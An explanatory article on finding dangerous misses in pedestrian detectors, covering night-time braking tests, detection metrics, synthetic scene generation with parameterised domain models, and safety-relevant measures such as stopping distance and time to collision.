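# Testing pedestrian detection with parameterised synthetic scenes

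## What a pedestrian detector does and why average scores hide dangerous misses

A pedestrian detector is a trained model that marks people in a camera image, either by drawing a box around each person or by labelling the pixels they cover. Many automatic emergency brakes in ordinary cars rely on such models, and automated vehicles need them to plan a path through a city street. To test a detector with parameterised synthetic scenes, testers describe a traffic scene by properties they can set, such as the angle of the sun, the colour of a coat or the distance to the car. They then render many variants by computer and look for the settings under which the detector misses someone. Testers use this method because a detector can do well on a large collection of photographs and still repeatedly miss particular people in particular conditions.

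### A braking test at night

*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) shows this kind of failure in real cars. It reports tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. The researchers drove three small SUVs from model year 2023 at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road in the dark. The mannequin wore black, black with a retroreflective running jacket, black with retroreflective strips 3 cm wide on the limbs and joints, or white. The researchers lit the crosswalk to an average of 0, 10 or 20 lux, of which US federal guidance recommends the last. The mannequin could start from either side of the road, so there were 24 combinations with low beams, and the researchers added two with high beams and black clothing. Each car made up to three runs per combination, 167 runs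 in all.

The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of the runs, a figure that fits none of the three. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester did so once in 53 runs. For the two weaker cars, IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) lists how much of their speed they shed on average under low beams:

| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
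|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Reflective strips on moving joints help human drivers recognise a walking person, but they eliminated whatever braking these two cars had done for plain black clothing. Extra street light helped the Mazda a great deal when the mannequin wore black, a little when it wore the jacket, and not at all when it wore white. The Honda braked less hard for white clothing at 20 lux than at 10. This drop is weak evidence, because each cell of the table comes from at most six runs and the researchers ran no significance tests. They saw no sign that more light did harm.

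Kidd and Spivey suspect that the strips broke the figure into pieces that the software no longer recognised as one human form. Their data cannot confirm or rule this out because they measured the braking of complete systems, two of which had radar as well as cameras. When a car failed to slow, its detector may have missed the mannequin, or a later stage may have failed to act after the detector found it.

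A later test by AAA, the American motoring association, points to the same conclusion. For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), AAA drove four cars of model years 2024 and 2025 at the same speed towards a crossing dummy, five times per condition. At night, with ordinary clothing and no street lights, the cars avoided the dummy in 60% of runs, up from none in AAA's 2019 test. That average covers a Toyota Camry that avoided the dummy in all five runs, a Tesla Model 3 that avoided it in four, a Honda Accord in two and a Chevrolet Malibu in one. AAA then dressed the dummy in the high-visibility shirt and trousers that American road workers wear. By day the Accord avoided it every time. At night the Accord neither warned nor braked in any of the five runs, although it had avoided the dummy in ordinary clothing in two of its night runs.

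### From an image to a list of people

The detector inside such a system is a neural network. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design (the paper carries a 2022 copyright, and its detectors date from that period). The first part of the network, the backbone, turns the image into maps of visual features. Three small output layers then process these maps. One scores how likely each position is to be the centre of a pedestrian, another estimates the person's height there, and the third slightly corrects the position. Together, these outputs give candidate boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1.

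The detector usually produces several overlapping candidate boxes for one person. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box in each cluster and drops the others. The detector then reports only the remaining boxes that score above *c*, the confidence threshold set by the engineer.

To grade the result, the tester compares the reported boxes with the true ones, the ground truth. They never match to the pixel, so the tester needs a rule for what is close enough. The usual one is intersection over union:

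IoU = (area that both boxes share) / (area that the two boxes cover together)

IoU runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones, and by convention a detection counts if its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.5. For example, suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector reports a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6 and the pedestrian counts as found. If the reported box is another 5 pixels to the right, the IoU falls to 2,500/5,500, or about 0.45. The network still responded to the person, but the tester now counts two errors: a miss (false negative), because no box matches the pedestrian, and a false alarm (false positive), because the reported box matches no pedestrian.

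Other detectors label pixels instead, a task known as semantic segmentation. The network assigns every pixel a class such as road, car or person. Testers compute the IoU for each class over all its pixels, then average over the classes. Unlike box scores, which count each person once, this score gives more weight to people who cover more pixels. A pedestrian 50 pixels tall covers about a fourteenth of the area of one 190 pixels tall, so a detector can miss the smaller one entirely with little effect on its score.

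The threshold sets the trade between the two kinds of error. A lower *c* lets through more faint candidates, which reduces misses and adds false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for phantoms is a hazard too. Testers therefore report the miss rate, misses divided by all true pedestrians, together with the number of false alarms per image. The standard benchmark figure, the log-average miss rate, takes the miss rate at nine settings between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image, and forms their geometric mean:

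log-average miss rate = exp[(ln *m*₁ + ln *m*₂ + … + ln *m*₉) / 9]

No threshold removes the trade-off between missed pedestrians and false alarms. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors and tested them on foreground pedestrians, meaning those in clear view and within about 22 metres, which they calculated as the stopping distance of a car doing 30 km/h. Even with the threshold as low as 0.01, seven of the 44 detectors still missed foreground pedestrians, though never more than one in 348. When each detector was set to the threshold where it missed the fewest foreground pedestrians, even the one with the fewest "ghosts", or false alarms with no pedestrian anywhere near, produced 0.48 of them per image.

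### What an average conceals

Suppose a detector finds 97% of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set and misses the other 300. If 100 of the 10,000 are children at night and the detector misses 60 of them, its miss rate is 60% for these children and 2.4% (240/9,900) for everyone else. The detector is about 25 times as likely to miss a child at night as any other pedestrian in the set, but the 97% average doesn't show this difference.

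Any overall miss rate is the average of the groups' miss rates, weighted by each group's share of the data. The night-time children make up 1% of this set, so they can change the overall detection rate by at most one percentage point, from 96.6% if the detector finds none of them to 97.6% if it finds all of them. The overall rate can even improve while the detector misses more of the children. If a new version cuts the other misses from 240 to 180 but raises those among the children from 60 to 80, the overall detection rate rises to 97.4%, and a team that watches only that number will ship the new version.

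Those numbers are invented, but real detectors show the same pattern. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that all 24 of the top-performing methods of the time missed children more often than adults. The average gap across the methods it compared was small, 0.04 in miss rate. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) ran eight newer detectors on four collections of real images and put the average difference at 20.14%, with children missed significantly more often in 30 of the 32 pairings of detector and collection. The cause is less clear. Children are rarer in street photographs, partly because they are in school when the recording cars are out, so detectors have fewer examples to learn from. Children are also small, and detectors perform poorly on small objects of any kind. Adding more pictures of children would fix the shortage of examples but perhaps do little about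 the difficulty with small objects.

Detection also varies with factors other than age. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, compared five specialised pedestrian detectors with three variants of the general-purpose YOLOv12 and found that hiding a person's lower body hurts detection more than hiding the upper body or head. This is a problem on streets lined with parked cars, which can hide pedestrians' legs. The detector with the lowest overall miss rate, Cascade R-CNN, also showed the smallest differences between groups, so a better average can come with fairer treatment, though it does not guarantee it.

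The choice of benchmark can also skew the average. Scores on CityPersons, a widely used collection of European street photographs, normally refer to a "reasonable" subset of people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Feifel and colleagues counted 1,269 clearly visible background figures in its validation images against 348 in the foreground, so the score mostly measures how well a detector finds distant people. This can change how detectors rank. Of the four designs they tested, the one that came last on the standard score (a log-average miss rate of 11.6%) beat the one that came second (10.5%) when they counted only foreground pedestrians and ghosts, scoring 1.9% against 2.8%. A pedestrian's size in pixels only partly determines whether missing them is dangerous at a given moment.

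Averages in crash statistics can also hide dangerous conditions. Pedestrian braking systems cut the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% on average, according to IIHS. Streetsblog (2022) reported that, in the institute's analysis of more than 1,500 crashes, the systems cut the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32% in daylight and 33% on lit roads after dark, but made no difference on unlit roads at night. About a third of US pedestrian deaths between 2015 and 2019 happened on unlit roads at night.

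### Why testers turn to simulation

Recording more traffic helps only up to a point, because combinations of rare conditions are rarer still. In the example above, 10,000 pedestrians included 100 children at night. If one in ten of those children is half hidden by a parked car, and one in ten of these wears something reflective, only one case remains, which is too few to estimate a miss rate. People also have to label the images, and they make mistakes. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), experts audited 200 images whose pedestrian labels annotators had already checked and corrected, and still found two people without a box, a rate of about 0.5%. At that rate, 50 people in 10,000 would have no box, nearly as many as the missed children in the example.

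Testers can stage rare cases on a track instead of waiting for them to occur, using dummies because no one can send a child in front of a moving car at night. But each added condition multiplies the number of combinations to test. The IIHS needed 24 combinations per car for one adult mannequin under low beams. Three more yes-or-no choices, such as a child instead of an adult, a wet road and a parked car in the way, would make it 192. Kidd and Spivey also worry that, because test mannequins follow a common specification, manufacturers may end up with systems that work on the mannequin and little else.

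In a simulated scene, the tester can change a pedestrian's coat without changing anything else in the picture, as often as needed and at no risk to anyone. The program that draws the pedestrian also records which pixels it drew, so the labels are produced with the image. Grau and Hagn (2023), in *VALERIE22*, describe a synthetic dataset from Intel Labs that records each person's distance and angle to the camera and the pixel-exact share of the body that other objects hide. They argue that driving a virtual car over long distances covers few of the conditions that limit perception, so they prefer to compose scenes and vary their parameters deliberately.

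Road tests are still necessary. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, point out that real sensors interact with the real environment in ways that are hard to simulate. A detector may also behave differently on rendered people than on photographed ones, a difference known as the sim-to-real gap, so no simulated result is certain to hold for real pedestrians.

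Much of the method comes from KI Absicherung (roughly "AI safeguarding"), a German project that used pedestrian detection as its test case for how a manufacturer might argue, with evidence, that a trained model is safe enough. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, the Volkswagen-led project ran from July 2019 to June 2022 with 24 partners and a budget of €41 million. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes a successor that also works on pedestrian detection, with real and synthetic data, and runs until February 2028.

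The safety standard ISO 21448 provides the formal reason for the search. It covers accidents in which nothing in the car is broken but the function is not good enough for the situation, and it calls for developers to identify the events that trigger such behaviour. The preliminary version that Hoss and colleagues reviewed did not specify how to carry out the perception tests.

Engineers look for these misses and try to fix them in a repeated process. They start from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the driving function is specified to work, such as road types, weather and light, and describe it as a list of scene parameters with their possible values. They use the list to render scenes, run the detector on them, and record whether it found each pedestrian and in what circumstances. They then look for combinations of values where misses are concentrated, and check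 whether the training data contain few examples of those combinations. Where that seems to be the cause, they add images of those combinations, retrain the detector, and test it on scenes it has not seen, checking the other combinations as well as the ones they meant to improve. They then repeat the search, because the retrained detector is a new model and may have new failures.

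## Building test scenes from parameters

An operational design domain may specify only city streets by day and night, but a program that draws a street needs each person's position and clothing and the height of the sun. To generate scenes from the specification, engineers build a domain model, which consists of a list of scene parameters and constraints on which values can occur together.

### From an open street to a table of values

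Researchers at Bosch worked out such a model for a scenario from the European car-safety ratings, in which a child crosses the road in front of an approaching car at a junction. Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, set it out as a Zwicky box, a table that gives each dimension of the scene a row and lists the values it can take:

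| Dimension | Number of values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 4 | morning, day, evening, night |
| Haze or fog | 2 | no, yes |
| Street condition | 5 | dry, wet, icy |
| Sky | 3 | cloudy, clear |
| Rain | 2 | no, yes |
| Reflection on the road | 2 | no, yes |
| Shadow on the road | 2 | no, yes |
| Type of person | 2 | adult, child |
| Pose | 3 | pedestrian, jogger, cyclist |
| Contrast with background | 2 | low, high |

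A scene takes one value from every row, so the box describes 4 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 11,520 scenes. Constraints exclude the scenes that cannot exist. Gladisch and colleagues give the example that a wet or icy street must always show reflections. Two of the five street conditions are wet or icy, and half of the scenes with those conditions have no reflection, so this rule removes a fifth of the total, 2,304 scenes, and leaves 9,216. Testers don't need to render all of these, because 21 well-chosen scenes contain every permitted pair of values. Constraints can also express the limits of the ODD, for example by excluding snow if a driving function is not meant to work in it.

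Constraints can be too loose or too strict. With only the reflection rule, the box still allows 1,152 scenes in which rain falls on a dry street. A tester could waste rendering time on them or report a failure that hardly any driver will encounter. A rule that is too strict does more harm because it removes real situations, and the results don't show that they are missing. For example, wet asphalt does not always reflect visibly, so a rule that requires reflections on wet streets would exclude real scenes. The Bosch researchers offer their rule only as an illustration.

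In larger models, a program can check the rules. Murschitz, Zendel and colleagues, in *An Experience Report on Requirements-Driven Model-Based Synthetic Vision Testing*, tested a system that detects other aircraft from a light plane, but their procedure would also work for street scenes. Some of their rules state which objects can exist and which parameters describe them. Others relate objects to one another. In an overtaking scenario, for example, the other aircraft has to start behind the plane carrying the camera. The program draws a set of parameter values and checks it against the rules. If the values break a rule, it draws again, and after a certain number of failures it uses a logic solver to construct a valid scene. If the solver finds no valid scene, the rules contradict each other.

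For the domain model at Bosch, specialists in driver assistance describe the base context, which is the fixed setting of roads, buildings and vegetation. Computer-vision specialists describe the visual appearance, such as light, weather and reflections. Clothing also belongs with appearance, though none of the ten rows above covers it. This split lets testers show the same junction in different light and weather. For the base context, Gladisch and colleagues wrote one box with seven dimensions for the road, including its shape and elevation, and another with eight for its lanes, including their width and the colour of the markings. These two boxes alone allow about 1.8 trillion combinations.

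One value per row is still an abstract description. "Day, dry street, cloudy sky, child, high contrast" fits many different pictures, so someone has to choose the exact sun angle, the coat and the child's position on the road. Testers also cannot set every value directly. Contrast depends on the coat, the wall behind it and the light, so they have to render the scene before they can measure the contrast.

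### The VALERIE pipeline

Grau and Hagn made their VALERIE22 dataset with a pipeline that carries out these steps automatically. A generator first lays out the street by setting the width of the road and the pavement, the surface materials and the kind of neighbourhood, such as tall houses, suburban homes or a park. One part of the dataset includes 150 street widths between 3 and 24 metres.

Another program then places the assets, which are reusable 3D models of people, cars, trees and signs. Each placement rule specifies an area, the assets allowed there and their density, and random numbers determine the rest. The program enforces minimum distances and rejects any object that would overlap another. The team records the random seed so that it can reproduce any scene exactly. It had about 500 assets for its main experiments, including about 180 people and 60 buildings.

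The pipeline can vary individual properties of a finished scene: where a person stands and which way they face, what stands in front of them, where the camera is, and the time of day, which determines the sun's position. Each property has a name, and the tester gives it a distribution, a range and a step. For example, a tester can give `scene.person-1.pos.x` the distribution `UNIFORM`, a range of 1.5 to 5.5 and a step of 1.0. The program then renders the scene five times, with the first person at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 metres along one axis.

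If the tester declares the same range for the other axis, the person stands in 25 spots. One image per spot for every full hour from 6:00 to 20:00 makes 375 images of one person in one street. VALERIE takes 10 to 15 minutes to render a frame, so the series needs about 62 to 94 hours of computing. The team's six servers could finish it in 10 to 16 hours if each rendered one frame at a time. Testers can also draw values at random instead of rendering every combination, and the program records each drawn value with the image.

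The rendered picture is cleaner than a photograph, so a sensor model then imitates a camera. It adds random noise, sets the exposure from the distribution of brightness in the image and applies the non-linear brightness curve of ordinary image files. It also adds blur and chromatic aberration, the colour fringes that a lens leaves along edges. The developers adjusted these effects to match the camera used for Cityscapes, the collection of European street photographs that CityPersons is based on.

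Test images should include camera noise, because a noise-free image can lower a detector's score for reasons unrelated to the street scene. In *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, Hagn (2024), one of the developers, ran three segmentation networks on images with increasing amounts of noise. All three eventually did worse, but the two trained on Cityscapes and on VALERIE images first improved with a little noise, which Hagn attributes to similar noise in their training images.

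Finally, the pipeline writes the metadata, with an entry for each person. To measure how much of a person is hidden, it renders their whole outline and compares it with the pixels visible in the finished scene. In one entry that Grau and Hagn print, a person 69.9 metres from the camera has an outline of 315 pixels. Another object covers 309 of them, an occlusion of 98%, leaving six visible. If a detector misses this person, a tester can see from the entry that no detector could have recognised them.

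The entry also identifies the object blocking the view of the person and gives the person's brightness and contrast with the background. Other files link each object to its 3D model by an asset number, so a tester can see when a detector keeps missing the same model. But the public dataset doesn't include the catalogue describing the models, so anyone outside the project has to look at the pictures to learn what the missed person is wearing.

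### Physically based rendering and game engines

VALERIE is slow because its renderer, the Cycles engine of the free 3D program Blender, calculates how light travels through the scene, including soft shadows and light that bounces off walls. Grau and Hagn preferred it to game engines, which sacrifice some of this accuracy for speed and typically produce only 8 bits per colour channel and basic shadows. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator popular with researchers, runs on a game engine and needs much less computation. A CARLA dataset from 2026, described below, has 177,231 frames. At VALERIE's pace, one machine would need three to five years to render that many.

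The two approaches have moved closer together. KI Absicherung, the German project behind VALERIE, also produced the SynPeDS dataset, using one toolchain that ran on Blender and another that ran on Unreal Engine 4, the game engine behind CARLA. The dataset's makers did not need real-time speed, so they chose the game engine's high-quality settings and later turned on ray tracing for shadows and reflections. *SynPeDS* (Stauner, Blank and colleagues, 2022), a paper that Hagn co-wrote and reprints in his dissertation, explains that nobody knew how faithful the images had to be for training and testing pedestrian detectors.

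Their own comparison gives no simple ranking. They trained the same segmentation network on several synthetic datasets and measured how well it labelled people in real photographs:

| Real photographs | Trained on Synscapes | Trained on GTA V | Trained on SynPeDS | Trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (Europe) | 73% | 54% | 73% | 79% |
| BDD100K (North America) | 21% | 47% | 36% | 47% |
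| India Driving Dataset | 44% | 77% | 59% | 72% |

The figures are IoU values for people. Synscapes consists of 25,000 physically based images designed to resemble Cityscapes. As training data, it did well on Cityscapes and poorly elsewhere. The GTA V set has about as many images, taken from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. It matched or beat real Cityscapes photographs as training data for the North American and Indian streets. The datasets differ in both content and rendering, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rendering, and good training images may not be equally good for testing. Still, the results suggest that accurate lighting does not make up for a narrow range of people and places.

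The available metadata depend more on what the developers chose to record than on the renderer. Synscapes' *Dataset layout, features and annotations* describes metadata that include the visible share of each object, which human annotators find hard to estimate. Commercial simulators can add data from other sensors. AITHENA's *Synthetic data set generated using Simcenter Prescan* (2025) describes a dataset that covers only one simple scenario, in which a pedestrian crosses in front of a car. The dataset contains camera images, laser-scanner points, radar data, exact depth maps and a unique number for every object.

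The simulator also limits what testers can vary. The technical university in Ingolstadt (THI) had to extend CARLA 0.9.6 because the standard version lacked working car lights and some of the weather conditions the university wanted. Testers whose domain model included "headlights on" could not have rendered it with that version. In VALERIE, pedestrians follow fixed movements and do not react to the car, so every run is exactly repeatable. This is enough to test a detector on its own, but testing a whole automated car would require pedestrians who respond to it.

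### SynPeDS and newer datasets

SynPeDS contains more than 200,000 frames of urban scenes around five junction layouts. Its distinguishing feature is its metadata, which has more than 50 entries for each pedestrian. The project team derived these entries from an ontology, a structured description of everything in the scene that might affect detection. A number links each pedestrian to a 3D model and a recorded movement. Many of the poses come from motion capture of real people. The metadata includes the height difference between shoulders and toes, a simple measure of pose that is large for someone standing and small for someone crouching or lying down. It also includes the person's position on a map of the street, so a tester can judge whether an automatic brake would need to react. The team kept some of the 3D people out of the training data so that testers can try a detector on new people.

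The project expanded the dataset in deliveries it calls tranches. The number of person models rose from 13 to 89, or 52 if the same person in different clothes counts once. The fifth tranche added metadata on occlusion, which testers can use to check whether occlusion explains a missed detection. The sixth added wet roads and sun glare, the seventh fog, and the eighth night scenes.

A placement rule can also leave gaps that no list of parameters shows. Hagn plotted where people stood in the third tranche and found nearly all of them on the pavements on either side of the road. A network trained on that tranche detected a pedestrian standing in the road but labelled the asphalt under them as pavement. Tests that use only such scenes would hardly ever include people already in the road, who are most at risk.

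CARLA has a similar limitation. Its built-in pedestrians treat roads as obstacles when they plan a path, and only 9% of them cross. *ARCANE-PedSynth* (Riaz, Wielgosz and López Peña, 2026) presents a generator that takes control of selected pedestrians and lets the tester raise the share who cross to between 40% and 75%. It moves each pedestrian through 12 states, such as looking around, hesitating at the kerb, crossing, running, stopping in mid-road and retreating. Five character types set walking speed and caution. Elderly people walk at 0.6 to 1.0 metres per second and young people at 1.2 to 2.0.

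A pedestrian normally steps out only if the nearest approaching vehicle is far enough away in time:

time until the vehicle arrives > caution threshold + safety buffer + road width / walking speed

For example, someone who walks at 1.4 metres per second needs 5 seconds to cross a 7-metre road. With a threshold of 4 seconds and a buffer of half a second, the vehicle has to be more than 9.5 seconds away, which is about 106 metres at 40 km/h. The generator departs from this rule to produce more encounters. A pedestrian selected to cross commits to crossing once the car with the camera is 10 to 40 metres away. At 40 km/h, a car 40 metres away is only 3.6 seconds away, so pedestrians step out at much shorter gaps than the formula allows.

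With this generator, Riaz and colleagues made 533 clips with 3,426 pedestrians in 12 weather settings. The labels record each person's state in every frame, so a tester could check whether a detector misses people more often when they run or stop in mid-road. Riaz and colleagues instead used the clips to train a model that predicts who will cross, and they tested it only on simulated streets. They acknowledge that the 12 pedestrian states leave out much real behaviour, such as eye contact with drivers.

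A more basic problem for testing a detector is that the generator doesn't check whether something blocks the camera's view of a person. It labels anyone who is within 70 metres, in front of the camera, large enough in the image and inside its borders. Someone behind a parked van could therefore keep their label, and a detector that rightly reported nobody there would be marked as having missed someone. VALERIE's count of visible pixels prevents this error.

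### Conditions that nobody listed

Full coverage of a domain model means only that the tests include everything its developers thought of. The Bosch box has no row for clothing, so a tester could render all 9,216 permitted scenes and never show the detector the reflective strips that kept two cars from braking in the IIHS test. It has no row for occlusion either, so a person half hidden by a parked car may never appear.

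Experts think of different parameters, even within one project. KI Absicherung supported the work on the Bosch box, VALERIE and SynPeDS. The box includes ice and snow but not occlusion, while VALERIE and SynPeDS both record occlusion. SynPeDS gained fog and wet roads as it grew, but snow is not on its list of added features. The 2026 generator has no snow. Its 12 weather settings are fixed combinations, so fog occurs at noon and at night but never at dawn or sunset. Stauner and colleagues say they do not claim that SynPeDS is complete or free of bias.

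Testers can look for what is missing with a method from industrial safety. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a process part by part and asks what would happen if each quantity were too high, too low or absent. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, of the Austrian Institute of Technology, adapted the method to computer vision as CV-HAZOP. For a street lamp, these questions would lead a team to consider glare, darkness and perhaps flicker. The result is a checklist of situations that may impair vision, which testers can use to look for gaps in an existing dataset or to design a new one. The questions make an oversight less likely, but people have to answer them, so the checklist can still be incomplete.

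In *B-AIS*, Barzamini and Rahimi propose an automated process that measures how completely a model perceives the main concepts of a domain and the variants of each concept. For pedestrians, one variant might be a person in a wheelchair. The process saves the tester some work, but the result depends on how well the domain description covers the variants that exist on the road.

The test images can also show that the scenes are missing a dimension of variation. Hagn could not determine whether a pedestrian's vertical position in the image affected the miss rate, because the upper part of the image contained no pedestrians and the lower part very few. VALERIE's streets were flat and its camera always had the same tilt, so he concluded that future scenes should include more camera angles. Unexplained results can be a clue too, as when detection in a VALERIE occlusion experiment varied widely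 among people who were equally hidden, so something other than occlusion must have mattered.

Testers can also prepare for a property missing from their scene parameters before they know what it is. After generating 420 combinations of road and lane properties, Gladisch and colleagues added road friction as a new dimension with four values, from very low to high. When all 420 scenes had normal friction, covering every pair of values took 63 more scenes. When friction was instead assigned to the original 420 at random, nine of ten trials already covered every pair, and the tenth needed one more scene. It therefore helps to vary and record properties that nobody yet suspects are relevant, as far as the simulator allows.

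The remaining option is to make the domain smaller. AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MORESMIRK datasets* belong to SMIRK, a pedestrian-detection system with a deliberately narrow operational design domain: a straight rural road through open country, in clear weather, with no other traffic. The scenes contain eight pedestrian models and five plain grey shapes. Experts can examine a list this short much more thoroughly, but eight models still leave out most of the people who might cross such a road.

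## Deciding which missed pedestrians matter for safety

Running the detector on the rendered scenes gives testers a list of the pedestrians it missed. Many of these misses would harm nobody. A car doing 50 km/h takes 7.2 seconds to reach a person standing on the pavement 100 metres ahead, and a camera that records ten images a second gives the detector about 70 more chances to find them. The same car reaches a person standing in the lane 15 metres ahead in 1.1 seconds. Testers therefore single out safety-relevant misses, where the vehicle must perceive the pedestrian at that moment to avoid a collision.

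The usual benchmark rules don't distinguish missed pedestrians who matter for safety from those who don't. The "reasonable" subset of CityPersons excludes a child who steps out from behind a parked car with half their body hidden, however close the approaching car is. Feifel and colleagues argue that an evaluation has to include people directly in front of the approaching car.

### Stopping distance

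A car that has to stop for someone keeps its speed *v* during the delay *t* between the camera image and the moment the brakes take hold, and covers *v·t* in that time. It then slows at a constant rate *a*. It needs *v/a* seconds to stop, at an average speed of *v*/2, so it travels another *v*²/(2*a*). The stopping distance is the sum:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a car travels 6.9 metres during a half-second delay before braking. If it then brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road, it travels another 13.8 metres, for a total of about 21. If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², braking takes 24.1 metres and the total is about 31. The car can therefore stop for a person 25 metres ahead on the dry road, but on the wet road it will hit them even if the detector finds them immediately. If the car is 21 metres from a person on the wet road when the delay begins, it hits them at about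 33 km/h.

Rain therefore adds people to the group that the detector must not miss, and it can also make people harder to recognise. A tester who applies the dry limit of 21 metres to every scene will ignore misses between 21 and 31 metres in the scenes where rain makes them more likely.

The result also depends on the assumed delay and braking. With the values above, a car doing 30 km/h stops after 9 metres on a dry road. Feifel and colleagues calculated 22 metres for the same speed, so they must have assumed a longer delay or gentler braking, or added a safety margin.

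A detector is good enough for a given speed if it finds everyone in the car's path up to at least the stopping distance. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2021), in *From Evaluation to Verification*, proposed a measure that testers can compare with this distance directly. For every distance *d*, they take the lowest IoU of any pedestrian at that distance or closer. They then look for the largest *d* at which this lowest value still reaches a threshold δ:

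IoUdist(d) = min { IoU(p) : dist(p) ≤ d }

dIoU_δ = max { d : IoUdist(d) ≥ δ }

They tried it on a segmentation network with 486 images from the CARLA simulator, containing 1,196 pedestrians between 2 and 120 metres away. The average IoU fell steadily with distance. The network found everyone up to 33 metres away with an IoU threshold of 0.5, and up to 54 metres with a lenient threshold of 0.15. On the assumptions above, 33 metres is enough to stop from about 66 km/h on a dry road and 52 km/h on a wet one. But every image showed a daytime scene in the same weather, so the network might not find everyone up to 33 metres in rain. The training and test images also came from the same virtual town.

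Because the measure depends on the worst case, a single pedestrian can determine it. One apparent failure in the experiment was a labelling error, in which the box for one pedestrian also contained another about 52 metres nearer or farther away. Such an error would barely change an average over 1,196 people, but it can shorten the reported distance by many metres. Adding test images can shorten the distance but never lengthen it, so testers should compare two detectors on the same images.

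### Time to collision

Time to collision (TTC) accounts for how fast the car and the pedestrian approach each other, which distance alone does not. In the simplest case, it is the distance between them divided by their closing speed. If the pedestrian is standing in the lane, a car doing 50 km/h needs a TTC of at least 1.5 seconds to stop in time on the dry road and 2.2 seconds on the wet one. These values are the stopping distances divided by the car's speed. A tester can set such a threshold and calculate the miss rate only for pedestrians whose TTC is below it.

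The simple version assumes that both keep their speed and direction. Someone walking along the pavement then has no TTC at all, because their path never meets the car's, although they may turn and cross. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems*, therefore calculate the worst case. They work out the reachable set of each party, which contains every state it could get to within a given time, however unlikely. The TTC is the earliest time τ at which the two sets overlap:

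TTC = min { τ : R_car(τ) ∩ R_pedestrian(τ) ≠ ∅ }

Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second is 20 metres from a pedestrian who is walking along the pavement, 3 metres from the lane. If the pedestrian can run at 3 metres per second, they can be in the lane after one second, and the car arrives after two. A collision is possible within two seconds, so this pedestrian matters for safety even though they will probably stay on the pavement.

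Lyssenko and colleagues found that, on real street recordings, this measure identifies potentially dangerous encounters in which the detector fails. Two networks with comparable scores differed significantly in the number of such encounters.

Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, published figures that show how the ranking can change. They used nuScenes, another collection of real recordings, and called a pedestrian critical if the worst-case TTC was below 1.7 seconds and the distance below 20 metres. Only 159 pedestrians in the validation data met both conditions, about 2% of the total. The researchers trained two detector designs, FCOS and RetinaNet, in three ways each. Standard training gives little weight to examples that the network already recognises well. One variant reduced this discount for all examples,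 and another reduced it only for pedestrians in danger. Average precision in the table is a standard score that combines misses and false alarms over all confidence thresholds, and the last column converts the published percentages into people:

| Detector | Training | Average precision | Critical pedestrians found | Critical pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | standard | 0.476 | 91.8% | 13 |
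| FCOS | smaller discount for those in danger | 0.474 | 95.0% | 8 |
| FCOS | smaller discount for all | 0.457 | 83.0% | 27 |
| RetinaNet | standard | 0.441 | 88.1% | 19 |
| RetinaNet | smaller discount for those in danger | 0.440 | 90.6% | 15 |
| RetinaNet | smaller discount for all | 0.429 | 89.9% | 16 |

The FCOS detector with the smaller discount for all examples ranks third on average precision but last on critical pedestrians. An engineer who chose by average precision would prefer it to every RetinaNet, although it missed at least eight more critical pedestrians than any of them. With the training method that Lyssenko and colleagues recommend, RetinaNet found four more critical pedestrians than with standard training and FCOS found five more, but differences this small could be chance. Both designs also date from before 2020.

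The limits of the critical zone suit a dry road but are too short for a wet one. At the assumed speed limit of 13.3 metres per second, a car with half a second's delay and wet-road braking of 4 m/s² needs 29 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.2 seconds without braking. Someone standing in the lane 25 metres ahead would fall outside the zone even though the car could not stop in time.

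Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, weight each object by how likely it is to interfere with the car's driving. They score safety separately from reliability, which requires that detection errors not keep disrupting the journey. *EPSM* (2025) combines several measures because TTC mostly covers what lies ahead of the car, and it includes a model built from real pedestrian accidents. Smajić (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, a Frankfurt master's thesis, deals with urban traffic. A more direct test would count a miss as relevant if it changes what the car's planning software does, but this requires a complete automated car instead of just a detector.

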